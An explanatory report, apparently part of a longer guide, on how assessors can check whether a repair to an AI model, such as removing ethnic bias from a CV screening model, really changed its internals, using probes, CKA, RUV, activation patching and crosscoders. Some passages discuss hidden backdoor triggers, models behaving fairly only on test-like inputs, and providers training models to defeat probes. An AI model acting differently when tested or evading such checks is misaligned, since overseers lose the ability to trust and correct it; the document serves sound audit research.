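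RepSelect still lowered the probability by about 13% compared with an original model that had gone through the same retraining. Sondej and colleagues point out that this reduction compounds over a long answer, because 0.87 to the 50th power is about 0.001. That calculation applies to one exact answer of 50 tokens, but a model can express the same cruelty in many other ways, so the chance of some harmful answer may fall much less.

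Splitting the data also protects less against new learning when the target is a tendency. A model that has just been trained on cruel answers about dogs may well give cruel answers about cats, even if it had never given a cruel answer before. The strong order for the screening company avoids this problem by using only hiring decisions without an ethnic gap.

That test may be too weak if some employers have biased records. The assessor could then also retrain the modified model and a model that never had the fault on biased decisions, and count how many decisions each needs before a two-point penalty appears. If the modified model needs 50 and the other needs 1,000, the old tendency was still easy to bring back. A good comparison model is hard to find, because a similar model from another company may learn faster or slower for reasons unrelated to bias.

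### What outside tests leave open

If none of ten thousand CV pairs fails the test, regulators can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such pairs would fail. Among a million applicants, that could still be 300 people. The figure also holds only for applications like those in the test. If employers start using the tool for apprentices, or applicants start sending CVs written by a new chatbot, the old result is weak evidence of how the tool will handle those applications.

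Rare triggers are easy to miss. Suppose the penalty appears only when a night nurse mentions a particular mosque's youth club, and one application in 100,000 does so. A random sample of 10,000 applications would have about a 10% chance of including at least one. Someone could also deliberately train a model to misbehave when a certain phrase appears. A relearning test might not reveal this, because the retrained copy might also behave normally until the phrase appeared. Testers can search for triggers, but they have to guess what kind to look for.

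The model may also treat test cases differently from real ones. Volkswagen deliberately designed its diesel cars to do this, with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI model could do it without anyone intending it. If the screening company repaired its model with invented CVs, the model might have learned to be fair only to CVs that look invented. An assessor can make this less likely by taking real applications and changing only the ethnic clues, but an edited CV may still look odd, for example if it lists fluent Tamil for someone with no apparent connection to the language. Unedited applications avoid that problem, but they don't come in matched pairs, so a gap between groups could also come from differences in experience.

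## Measuring whether internal representations changed

An assessor who can run both the original and the modified model can compare their activations as well as their answers. The comparison can show whether the model changed mainly on inputs connected with the fault. It can also expose a repair that stopped the old behaviour but left its internal representation in place, though proving that the representation is gone is much harder.

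### Recording activations from both models

For the screening model, the assessor might collect 500 CVs with ethnic clues and 500 controls without them. Each control should match a CV from the first group in occupation, experience and length. The assessor gives all 1,000 CVs to both models with the same instructions and saves the activations after every layer at the last token before the score. The model computes the score directly from the final layer's activations at that token, although earlier layers may also hold relevant information at other tokens.

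Recording the activations is easier than getting access to the model and choosing good controls. In a model with 60 layers of 8,000 units, recording every unit 1,000 times would produce 480 million numbers, which take up about a gigabyte.

Controls are necessary because almost any training shifts a model's activations. If the provider also taught the model to handle a new CV format, the activations would shift for every CV, with or without an ethnic clue. The controls should also include words about as rare as the clues. If training shifts the activations for rare words more than for common ones, "Tamil" will shift more than "French" even if the provider never tried to remove the bias.

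The assessor can compare the models unit by unit if one was developed from the other, because light fine-tuning leaves most units with roughly the same function. If the provider retrained from a new random starting point, unit 17 in the new model has no particular relation to unit 17 in the old one, so the assessor needs a measure that doesn't depend on which unit has which function.

### Probes and control tasks

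A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a model's activations. One of the simplest kinds, logistic regression, computes

$$P(\text{clue} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, and $w$ and $b$ are numbers that the probe learns. The model itself stays fixed. The assessor trains the probe on some CVs and tests it on others. If it finds the clue much more often than chance, the activations contain that information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

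A probe can also succeed because a layer has thousands of units, which let the probe divide a modest number of inputs into almost any two groups. A control task checks for this. The assessor randomly assigns each language on the CVs to one of two groups and trains the same kind of probe to predict the group. If the probes score 95% on ethnicity and 93% on the random groups, this kind of probe can evidently learn any grouping, so the ethnicity score shows little. If they score 95% and 55%, ethnicity is much easier to find in the activations than an arbitrary grouping.

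With faults like the screening model's, the clue to ethnicity is in the CV itself, so a probe on an early layer could probably detect the word "Tamil" even in an untrained network. An authority therefore can't sensibly demand that every probe for ethnicity fail.

Probes are more informative about facts that the prompt does not contain. If a prompt gives only a person's name, and a probe that was never trained on that person predicts their year of birth better than anyone could guess from the name, the information must have come from the model's weights.

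### What probes found in unlearned image classifiers

Gao and colleagues used probes to check methods that make an image classifier forget a whole class of pictures, such as aeroplanes. The final layer of such a network has one list of weights for each class, and the network picks the class whose weights best match the activations from the layer below. After unlearning, the researchers froze everything below the final layer and trained a new final layer on pictures of all ten classes, including the forgotten one. They repeated this with each class as the one to forget.

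| Network | Names the forgotten class | Probe recognises it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 77.4% |
| SalUn (retrains the weights most relevant to the class) | 0% | 92.6% |
| Random labels (trains on wrong names for the class) | 0% | 92.5% |
| UNSIR (damages the class with noise, then repairs the rest) | 0.5% | 85.3% |
| SCRUB (trains the network away from its old answers on the class) | 0% | 74.8% |
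| NegGrad+ (gradient ascent on the class, ordinary training on the rest) | 0% | 67.1% |
| SVD (suppresses directions that single out the class) | 0% | 61.8% |

All six methods worked when judged by their outputs, but the probe shows differences between them. Its scores need to be compared with its score on the retrained network, because the probe itself learns from labelled pictures what the forgotten class looks like. SalUn, random labels and UNSIR left the class easier to recognise than retraining did, and SalUn and random labels left it almost as easy to recognise as in the original network. The other three methods left it no easier to recognise than retraining did, so the "illusion" in the paper's title does not apply equally to every method.

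Baselines can also be unstable. On a harder set with 100 classes, the probe recognised the missing class 85% of the time in retrained networks, compared with 75% in the originals. These averages cover five classes, with 100 test pictures each, and the results varied widely between classes.

Gao and colleagues trace most of the apparent forgetting to the final layer. They measured how well the weights for class $k$ line up with the class's average activations:

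$$\left\| \frac{w_k}{\|w_k\|} - \frac{\mu_k - \mu_G}{\|\mu_k - \mu_G\|} \right\|$$

Here $w_k$ is the list of weights, $\mu_k$ is the class's average and $\mu_G$ is the average over all classes. The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. After unlearning, it grew for the forgotten class and stayed about the same for the others. The activations for aeroplanes still formed a recognisable cluster, but the final layer no longer matched it.

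They then let all six methods change only the final layer. SalUn still brought recognition of the forgotten class down to 0% and kept 93.4% accuracy on the rest, slightly more than when it could change the whole network. An assessor who looked only at outputs could not have told the two versions apart. Chen and colleagues similarly found that most methods mainly alter a language model's last layers. However, Gao and colleagues' probe reads only the activations that enter the final layer, so it can't show how much each earlier layer retains.

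Their proposed remedy ties each class's final weights to the class's average activations, which prevents training from turning the weights away from them. Combined with UNSIR, it cut the probe's success from 85.3% to 31.2%. But the network still named the forgotten class 12.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for ordinary UNSIR, so an authority that tested only outputs would have preferred ordinary UNSIR, even though it left more information inside the network. Gao and colleagues write that the remedy consistently leaves less information than retraining does, but in the ten-class experiment this was true of only three of the five methods they combined it with. With the other two, random-label and SalUn, the probe still recognised the class about 85% of the time.

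### Centred kernel alignment

The assessor has to tell a probe what to look for. Similarity measures instead compare everything that two models represent about a set of inputs. A popular one is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables of the two models' activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and shift every column so that its average is zero. The linear version is then

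$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^{\top} Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top} X\|_F \, \|Y^{\top} Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

A more intuitive way to get the same number is to make a table for each model showing how similar every input is to every other, and then compare the two tables. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, and runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means a perfect match.

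CKA compares relations between inputs, so it works on models whose units don't correspond. It can match the layers of identical networks trained from different starting points, which several older measures fail to do, according to *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021). Rotating or uniformly rescaling the activations doesn't change the CKA score, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) notes. This is useful to an assessor because neither operation removes any information.

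CKA's main weakness for judging repairs is that it can miss a small but important change. Suppose a model's activations vary equally along 100 directions, and a repair completely erases the only one that carries ethnicity. CKA would be √0.99, or about 0.995, and even closer to 1 if that direction accounted for less of the variation than the others. A high score therefore doesn't rule out a successful repair. A low score doesn't confirm one either, because training on a new CV format might lower CKA to 0.9 without affecting the bias.

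Small samples can also make unrelated representations look similar, as could happen with 100 CVs and 8,000 units, so the assessor should use many more inputs or a version of CKA that corrects for this. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) notes that CKA can understate the similarity between layers of different types, which matters if a provider changes the model's architecture. Researchers have built an unlearning test on CKA, but Gao and colleagues point out that it requires comparison with a model retrained without the unwanted data. Retraining a large language model would usually cost too much.

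### Representation Unlearning Verification

*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) proposes a test that needs no retrained model. Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV) checks whether a model changed more on the data it was supposed to forget than on data it was supposed to keep. It needs activations from the original and modified models but no weights, gradients or training records. An authority that must show its demands are proportionate may find it easier to justify asking for activations than for weights.

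RUV calculates four measures for each input:

| Measure | How it is calculated |
|---|---|
| Activation route shift | List the units above zero in each model, and the tenth of units with the strongest activations. Measure how little the lists overlap between models. |
| Representation shift (displacement) | Take the cosine of the angle between the two models' activations and subtract it from 1. |
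| Neighbourhood persistence gap | Find the ten most similar reference inputs in each model. Measure how little the two lists overlap. |
| Manifold rank drop (loss of support) | Rank how close the input lies to its nearest reference input of the same class, relative to how close reference inputs usually lie. Subtract the rank in the modified model from the rank in the original. |

The overlap of two lists is the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If seven of an input's ten neighbours stay the same, the overlap is 7/13, or 0.54, and the gap is 0.46.

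The measures can give conflicting results. If a repair moves an input and all its neighbours together, displacement is large but the neighbourhood gap is zero. If other inputs from the same class replace the old neighbours and lie just as close, the neighbourhood gap is large but the input has lost no support.

For each measure $j$, Zhou and colleagues calculate the average over the target inputs and subtract the average over equally many retained inputs. This gives the gap $G_j$. To find out how large a gap chance could produce, they shuffle the labels "target" and "retained" 1,000 times and recalculate the gap each time. If $\mu_j$ is the average of the shuffled gaps and $\sigma_j$ their standard deviation, the result is

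$$Z_j = \frac{G_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

The test takes the second-largest of the four $Z$ values, both for the modified model and for every shuffle. It sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of shuffles exceed. The model passes if its second-largest value is above the threshold, so at least two measures must exceed it. Each shuffle applies to all four measures at once, so the threshold accounts for their tendency to rise and fall together.

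Suppose an assessor adapts the test to the screening model. Displacement averages 0.40 on CVs with ethnic clues and 0.10 on the controls, and shuffling gives an average gap of zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. The real gap is 0.30, or six standard deviations. If the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations, displacement exceeds it, and the model passes if at least one other measure does too. If the controls had instead moved by 0.38, the gap would be only 0.02, or 0.4 standard deviations. The controls would have moved almost as far as the target CVs, so the model would have drifted with no sign of a targeted change.

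### How often RUV is right

Zhou and colleagues tested RUV on three image datasets with six unlearning methods, including full retraining. RUV recognised genuine unlearning in 98.9% of audits for requests to forget a whole class and in 94.9% for requests to forget a scattered tenth of the images. They also showed that a provider can pass output-based checks while leaving the internal representations unchanged. RUV rejected more than 99% of such submissions.

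It sometimes accepted other changes that were not the requested unlearning:

| What was done to the model | Wrongly accepted, whole class | Wrongly accepted, scattered images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary further training | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Unlearning of the wrong images | 2.4% | 6.3% |
| Extra training on the target images, which strengthened the knowledge | 3.2% | 7.1% |

Removing the comparison with retained images lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 84.2% for classes and from 95.7% to 77.4% for scattered images. Accuracy was highest when two measures had to agree. For classes, it fell to 94.5% when one measure was enough and to 91.9% when all four had to agree.

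These figures describe how well RUV detects that somebody ran an unlearning method, not whether the method removed the information. RUV accepted about 99% of SalUn's attempts to forget a class, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a probe still recognised the forgotten class 92.6% of the time after SalUn. The two teams trained their own networks with their own settings, so the results are not directly comparable. They are compatible, though, because SalUn can move a class's activations a long way and still leave them in a recognisable cluster.

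RUV can also pass a network when removal is incomplete. When Zhou and colleagues retrained a network on data that still included a quarter of the images they were supposed to remove, it passed 84% of the class audits and 65% of the others. An authority that required complete removal would need a stricter test.

Most of the experiments used ResNets, a common type of image classifier. RUV also did well on four image networks of other types, including a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Zhou and colleagues leave generative models to future work. Adapting the test to CVs would take some thought, because they have no natural equivalent of the image class used in the fourth measure. The assessor might treat applicants with the same occupation and experience as a class.

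Choosing which layers to measure would be another problem. Zhou and colleagues used the activations just before the final layer for whole classes, and averaged over the earlier parts of the network for scattered images. When they used the activations just before the final layer for scattered images, accuracy dropped from 95.7% to 74.2%. Nobody has established which layers to use for a bias in a language model, so an assessor would have to test different layers on models with known faults and repairs.

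Retraining may also be easier to recognise in these experiments than in practice, because Zhou and colleagues started their retrained networks from the same initial weights as the originals. Two of the measures compare the models unit by unit, so they could become uninformative if a provider started from new random weights. The neighbourhood and support measures should be less affected.

Each reported rate covers 1,000 audits, but the rates come from only ten original networks for each set of images. The test also assumes that the activations come from the submitted model, which the assessor has to establish separately.

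### Facts that a provider has added

Some repairs add information to a model. A provider might teach the screening model that a foreign nursing licence is equivalent to a domestic one, or replace a dangerous fact with a plausible falsehood. The assessor would want to know whether the model represents the new information the same way as the rest of its knowledge or merely repeats it when asked.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in language models, for example that people usually bake cakes at 450°F (the normal temperature is 350°F). They compared three methods: stating the fact in the prompt, editing particular weights, and fine-tuning the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treat the fact as true.

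Their first internal test used an ordinary truth probe. They trained it on the activations of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, using 200 general-knowledge questions with true and false answers, and then applied it to the planted facts. Whether a fact had been planted by prompting or by training on documents, the probe usually classified it as true and the real fact as false, unless the planted fact was absurd. But when challenged, the prompted models often gave up the planted fact, while the models trained on documents mostly kept to it. The probe had therefore failed to detect that prompting made only a shallow change, which the external test of challenging the models revealed.

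In a second, stricter test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and added 20 topics they had not planted. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe identified most of the planted falsehoods as false. Among those planted through documents, it missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. These were the most plausible falsehoods.

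The 20 planted true facts are an important control because, without them, the probe could learn to recognise any fact that came from synthetic documents, true or false. When Slocum and colleagues removed this control, the probe detected more of the falsehoods about earlier events. They also found that the probe relied partly on how "normal" a statement seemed, and that the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. A probe that distinguishes planted facts from ordinary ones may therefore have detected only the style of the training documents.

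An assessor can use the same control on a real repair. The provider would use its repair method to add a few harmless true facts to a test copy of the model. If a probe can also separate these facts from the model's ordinary knowledge, its success in separating the repaired fact shows little about whether the model treats the new fact as true.

In November 2026, Sutradhar and Roger used a different internal measure in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They fine-tuned small language models on documents about thousands of false facts, to make them treat any fact in a special part of the prompt as true. They then used a "Jacobian lens", which translates the activations in a middle layer into the words they point towards, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared.

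In the original model, these words appeared much more strongly when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained a true one. In the fine-tuned model, they appeared about as weakly with false facts as with true ones. Although the lens found no sign of disbelief, the fine-tuned model gave up its new facts under pressure more readily than models trained on documents about one fact each.

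Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded some models for using a false fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. This improved the scores, but they warn that it also made them harder to trust, because they had trained the models against one of their own measures. Similarly, if the screening company repairs its model by training it until a particular probe fails, the failure may show only that the company has learned to defeat that probe. The assessor should therefore train new probes after the company submits the model.

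Both papers deal with isolated facts. A tendency to mark people down is harder to express as a true or false statement, and Slocum and colleagues leave beliefs about values to future work.

### Why a changed representation may not be a removed one

The main objection to all these measurements is that a model can encode the same information in a new way. Suppose one unit is positive for one ethnic group and negative for another before the repair. After the repair, two units have the same sign for the first group and opposite signs for the second, and each unit is positive half the time for either group. Displacement would be large and a logistic regression probe would do no better than guessing, yet a slightly more complex probe could recover ethnicity perfectly.

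A probe can also fail because the test was too small. If it scores 52% on 400 CVs split equally between two groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 57%. So the model could still contain a weak signal, which could affect many people if thousands of employers use it.

Different tests can also disagree. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, cites research in which a model passed one criterion and failed another. The survey warns that companies could publish only the favourable results, and a company with ten probes and four similarity measures would have many results to choose from.

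Instead of testing whether the information is completely absent, an assessor can test a narrower claim, such as that none of the agreed probes recovers it from the modified model more than three percentage points better than from a model that never had it. Both sides would choose the probes, layers and sample size beforehand, including some probes that can find more complicated patterns. As with tests of outputs, the same probes must also recover the information from the original model. The assessor can then use a relearning test to look for information that the probes missed.

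This works best when a model without the unwanted knowledge exists, as it does for small image classifiers. For a large language model, the assessor may have to use an older version or a smaller model retrained without the data, and any difference could come from the models' age or size. The claim being tested also has to match the fault the order addresses. The strong order for the screening company allows the model to recognise ethnicity, so even a probe that detected ethnicity perfectly would not show a breach. The assessor would still need to alter the activations in an experiment to find out whether that representation affects the scores.

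## Showing that the internal change caused the new behaviour

A model can hold information that it doesn't use. To find out whether it uses a representation, an assessor has to alter that representation while the model is running and see whether the output changes.

### Information held and information used

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, gave three small open models 111 CVs for an IT job and changed only the names, which suggested different genders and races. They also measured how strongly each model represented the candidate as competent. To do this, they averaged the model's activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences typical of beginners. This gives a direction in activation space, and they used a CV's position along it as an internal competence rating.

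These ratings differed between demographic groups, but the hiring rates did not differ significantly. An assessor would therefore have found bias by reading only the activations, but not by reading only the decisions.

The model can still act on the rating. When Fuentes and Mueller pushed the smallest model's activations along the direction, it hired 74.6% of candidates instead of 49.6%. When they pushed the other way, it hired 24.8%. This technique, called steering, shows that a representation can influence decisions, but the push may be far larger than any natural difference between two applicants. Steering also changed the Llama model's decisions, even though its rejected candidates often had the higher rating. An assessor of the screening model would learn more by swapping the values that two real CVs produce, as the strong order requires.

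### Emergencies that a model represented but did not report

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, studied the opposite problem, a model that fails to act on information it ought to use. They gave language models 400 cases, each a description of a patient or a message from one. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases dangerous. Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model, flagged 65 of the 144, or 45%. A probe on its activations had a 98.2% chance of ranking a random dangerous case above a random harmless one.

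Basu and colleagues call this a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action, but that figure is too large. They subtracted a detection rate from a ranking score, which are different quantities. The software that read the model's answers also missed some warnings, and an improved version raised the detection rate to 73%. The probe may also have had an easy task. A physician had written 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that learned only to tell the physician's writing from real patient messages would score about 0.83.

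Their attempts to correct the missed cases are more informative. One attempt used Steerling-8B, a model built around named concepts, and the others used Qwen. One of the Qwen attempts used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a limited set of "features", each ideally representing one recognisable concept.

| Intervention | Missed dangers corrected | Correct detections lost |
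|---|---|---|
| Resetting danger-related concepts in Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Resetting random concepts in Steerling | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Fixing 20 danger-related autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching in the average difference between caught and missed cases | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering along a similar direction in the next layer | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The last two rows show the strongest setting tried. At a standard strength, both methods broke as many cases as they corrected. The autoencoder had identified 3,695 features associated with danger, yet fixing the top 20 changed nothing. Basu and colleagues suspect that later layers compensated for the change. The autoencoder may also have been poor, because it was trained on only about 63,000 tokens.

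The paper advises regulators to require empirical evidence that an interpretability tool helps people detect and correct errors. The advice also applies to repairs. The screening company could show that its modified model represents every applicant's qualifications accurately without showing that the model uses them to score applicants. The experiment covered two fairly small models and one task, and it tested only changes made while the model runs. Retraining might have worked better.

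### Neutralising race and gender in hiring models

An internal edit worked much better in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks. They asked models whether to interview candidates for IT jobs, using four different instructions not to discriminate. With short, simple prompts, the four open models' interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than two percentage points. Adding a company's name, location and culture raised the gap in one of them, Mistral Small, from 2 to 11 points. Across all the models and settings, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

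The models' written reasons did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the model's reasoning never mentioned either.

To build the edit, they ran each open model on invented texts about people of different races and genders. They averaged the activations for each group, and the difference between two averages gave a direction $u$, which they rescaled to length 1. They then calculated $b$, the midpoint between the groups along that direction. Whenever the model runs, the edit replaces its activations $v$ with

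$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Suppose White-coded CVs average 3 along the direction and Black-coded CVs average −1. The midpoint is 1, so the edit sets every CV's value along the direction to 1 and leaves the rest of its activations unchanged. Karvonen and Marks did this at every layer and every token, for race and gender together.

The edit usually brought the gap below one point and always below 2.5. It also worked when the only clue was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had built the directions from explicit statements and names in a different set of texts. General knowledge scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. One likely reason the results were better than in the medical study is that editing every layer leaves later layers little chance to restore what was removed. It may also be easier to stop a model from using information than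 to make the model act on it.

The result gives an assessor causal evidence, because if neutralising a direction closes the gap, the gap depended on what the model encoded there. The assessor can therefore use the edit to test a model instead of repairing it. Neutralising ethnicity should shrink the penalty in the original screening model but leave the modified model's scores almost unchanged.

The assessor should also edit one layer at a time, because a later layer may only be adding back the points that an earlier one takes off. Neutralising ethnicity in every layer removes both the penalty and the compensation, so the scores stay the same and the repair looks complete. If the assessor neutralises it only between those two layers, the compensation no longer depends on ethnicity and the penalty reappears in the scores.

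Karvonen and Marks covered only Black and White men and women, and their prompts generally lacked a detailed job description. They cite an earlier edit by Nguyen and Tan that roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models but carried over poorly to differently worded prompts. A direction built from names may not capture everything a model infers from languages or volunteering, so the assessor would need to check each kind of clue.

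Newer models may have no gap for an edit to remove. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found no significant racial gap in OpenAI's 2026 model, and the models it tested that were released since 2024 either favoured women or showed no gender gap. But a gap could still appear when the prompt includes an employer's details, so an assessor should test such prompts before concluding that the original model was fair.

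### Activation patching between two versions

Editing a direction requires the assessor to know which direction to edit. Activation patching asks less, because it copies activations from one version into the other. With the screening model, it would go like this:

1. The assessor chooses pairs of CVs on which the original model shows the penalty and the modified model doesn't.
2. The original model scores a CV, and the assessor saves its activations at one layer.
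3. The modified model scores the same CV, but at that layer the assessor overwrites its activations with the saved ones. The remaining layers then run as usual.
4. If the penalty returns, the difference between the two versions at that layer is enough to produce it.
5. The assessor repeats the experiment in reverse, copying the modified model's activations into the original. This should remove the penalty.
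6. The assessor also patches other layers and tries CVs without ethnic clues, to see whether the effect is specific.

The assessor must choose the layer carefully, because overwriting the last one makes the modified model reproduce the original's answer without showing how the model reached it. The two versions must also be closely related. If the provider retrained the model from new random weights, the later layers would receive activations they were not trained to process, and the output might be nonsense.

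### Comparing learned features with a crosscoder

Patching a whole layer can show that something in the layer affects the behaviour, but not which part. Model diffing is used to look for the individual features that differ between two versions of a model. One tool for this is a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once.

Both models read the same large collection of text, and the crosscoder receives their activations $x^{\text{orig}}$ and $x^{\text{mod}}$ at one layer. It turns each pair into a single list of features $z$, in which only a few may be active, and then rebuilds each model's activations with a separate set of directions:

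$$\hat{x}^{\text{orig}} = D^{\text{orig}} z, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{mod}} = D^{\text{mod}} z$$

Each feature $i$ now has one direction in each model, $d_i^{\text{orig}}$ and $d_i^{\text{mod}}$. Their lengths show where the feature matters:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{\text{orig}}\|}{\|d_i^{\text{orig}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{mod}}\|}$$

A value near 0.5 means both models have the feature, and a value near 1 means only the original has it. The analyst reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly to work out what it stands for, then steers the model with it to check whether it affects behaviour. If the screening company has removed the penalty, the assessor hopes to find a feature that lowers scores for certain applicants in the original and is missing from the modified model.

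*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) explains why the standard crosscoder tends to miss narrow fine-tuning. Training rewards the crosscoder for rebuilding activations accurately, and a rarely active feature contributes little to that. Only a few features can be active at once, so training favours common ones that both models share. The paper's version adds a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the models, and reserves 80% of the features for things that may differ. It also trains on each model's own answers, which bring out their differences.

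The method was tested on ten models with known changes, such as planted false facts, harmful advice or a secret word to conceal. It recovered relevant features in all ten and outperformed earlier methods based on sparse autoencoders. One model had picked up a hidden preference from training on number sequences, and one recovered feature responded to both cats and numbers. Results were similar without the fine-tuning data, which is useful if a provider refuses to share it. But simpler methods that don't learn a list of features did about as well.

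All ten models had gained a behaviour, while a repair is supposed to remove one. A repair may also leave a feature in place but stop activating it. $R_i$ could then stay near 0.5, and the crosscoder's ranking would miss the feature. Kassem and colleagues also steer the original models, because earlier research found that fine-tuning can activate a direction that the original model already had.

A crosscoder may also help when a provider replaces the underlying model. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama with Qwen, and an OpenAI model with a DeepSeek model, using 100 million pairs of activations for each comparison. They too checked relevant features by steering.

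### A transition report

Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that an explanation of a model update should explain the change itself, instead of describing each version separately. They set ten requirements for such an explanation:

| Requirement | What the analyst must do |
|---|---|
| Aligned measurement | Test both versions with the same prompts and settings |
| Localisation | Identify the layers or components that changed |
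| Contrastive relevance | Pick out the differences that go with the change in behaviour |
| Robustness | Get the same result with reworded prompts and repeated training |
| Specificity | Rule out effects that any further training would have |
| Causal verifiability | Show that altering the component alters the behaviour |
| Operability | Find something a developer can adjust to reverse the change |
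| Onset localisation | Find when the explanation first appears during training |
| Traceability | Link each claim to the data, prompts and settings behind it |
| Calibrated claims | Write clearly and separate correlations from causal findings |

To show how this might work, they fine-tuned a Qwen model with half a billion weights on bad medical advice. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models 93 descriptions of urgent symptoms. The share of cases in which the model recommended immediate care fell from 29.0% (27 cases) to 10.8% (10 cases).

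Comparing the modified model with the original revealed changes that examining the modified model alone did not. Ciaperoni and colleagues found that "headache" was the word in one prompt that most influenced the modified model's answer, but "mild" had gained the most influence since the modification. The two versions' activations differed most in the third-to-last of 24 layers, so they patched the original's activations into the modified model at that layer.

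Patching a late layer raised the rate from 10.8% to 22.6%, recovering about 65% of the drop. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 2.2 to 20.4 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about an eighth to all of the drop. Patching in reverse reduced the original model's rate to 10.8%, and patching an early layer recovered none of the drop. These results are good evidence that the two versions differ by that late layer in a way that affects the rate. They are weaker evidence about the mechanism, because a whole layer's activations so close to the output already contain much of the original model's answer.

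Ciaperoni and colleagues also trained a placebo model, another copy of the original trained with the same settings but on correct medical advice. It recommended urgent care in 36.6% of cases, not significantly different from the original. The drop therefore came from the bad advice and not from medical fine-tuning in general.

In a separate test with a Llama model, adding the words "but it's probably something serious" made the original model recommend urgent care more often but had hardly any effect on the model trained on bad medical advice. The words had no significant effect on a placebo trained on creative writing either, so the lost sensitivity was not specific to the medical training. Without the placebo, an assessor could have wrongly blamed the bad advice.

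A placebo for the screening model could be a copy that the company trained for the same length of time on pairs of CVs that differ only in layout. If that copy also lost the penalty, or its activations shifted in the same way, the company's account of its repair would be wrong.

Ciaperoni and colleagues compile the medical results into a sample transition report. It identifies both versions of the model, gives the size of the change, describes the evidence for its location and cause, and suggests a way to reverse it. It also lists what remains unknown, in this case when during training the behaviour changed. One part matches the findings to legal provisions, including the AI Act's rules on substantial modifications and serious incidents. Readers can easily mistake a report with these legal references for a compliance certificate. Ciaperoni and colleagues warn that it is not one, because whether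 the evidence satisfies a legal duty depends on the system, the jurisdiction and a legal assessment.

### Would two assessors agree?

An explanation is of little use as evidence if another competent analyst would reach a different one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often that happens with circuits, which are subsets of a network's connections that supposedly carry out a particular task. It studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

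To find a circuit, an analyst must choose a search method, a way of disabling connections, a measure of success and several other settings. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and took every option from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the required threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file under Annex IV, for example that the behaviour depends on a small number of components in the late layers.

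The flip rate is the chance that two different combinations lead to different statements. If $n_c$ of the $N$ combinations produce statement $c$, it is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

The two statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. Some of these pairs differed only in the size of the circuit, which is not a contradiction. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations, was that the behaviour lies in many components of the early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that it lies in a few components of the late layers. These two statements are incompatible, and nearly a quarter of all pairs consist of one of each. The circuits also had little in common, with the median pair sharing 4% of their connections.

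Mahale proposes that a provider should be allowed to file a statement only if enough defensible analyses agree on it:

$$\pi^* = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N} \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the share of analyses that support the most common statement, and $\alpha$ is the share of disagreement that the authority tolerates. Even with a generous tolerance of 20%, 80% of analyses would have to support the statement, about twice the share that did. The choice of success measure had the most influence, but standardising it still left a flip rate of 59.4%.

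The criterion is useful because an authority can apply it without deciding which settings are right. But a provider could manipulate it by listing only settings that give the same result, or by making its statement so vague that most analyses support it. And if every analysis has the same flaw, they may all support a false conclusion.

There are good reasons not to apply the 73.2% figure to every kind of internal evidence. Mahale tested only one task on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, and a replication on another small model, Pythia-160m, was still pending in August 2026. Differences in circuit size also caused much of the disagreement. Among circuits of the same size, the flip rate was 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. The method therefore does find something real, but a 27.5% flip rate is still far too high for a filing.

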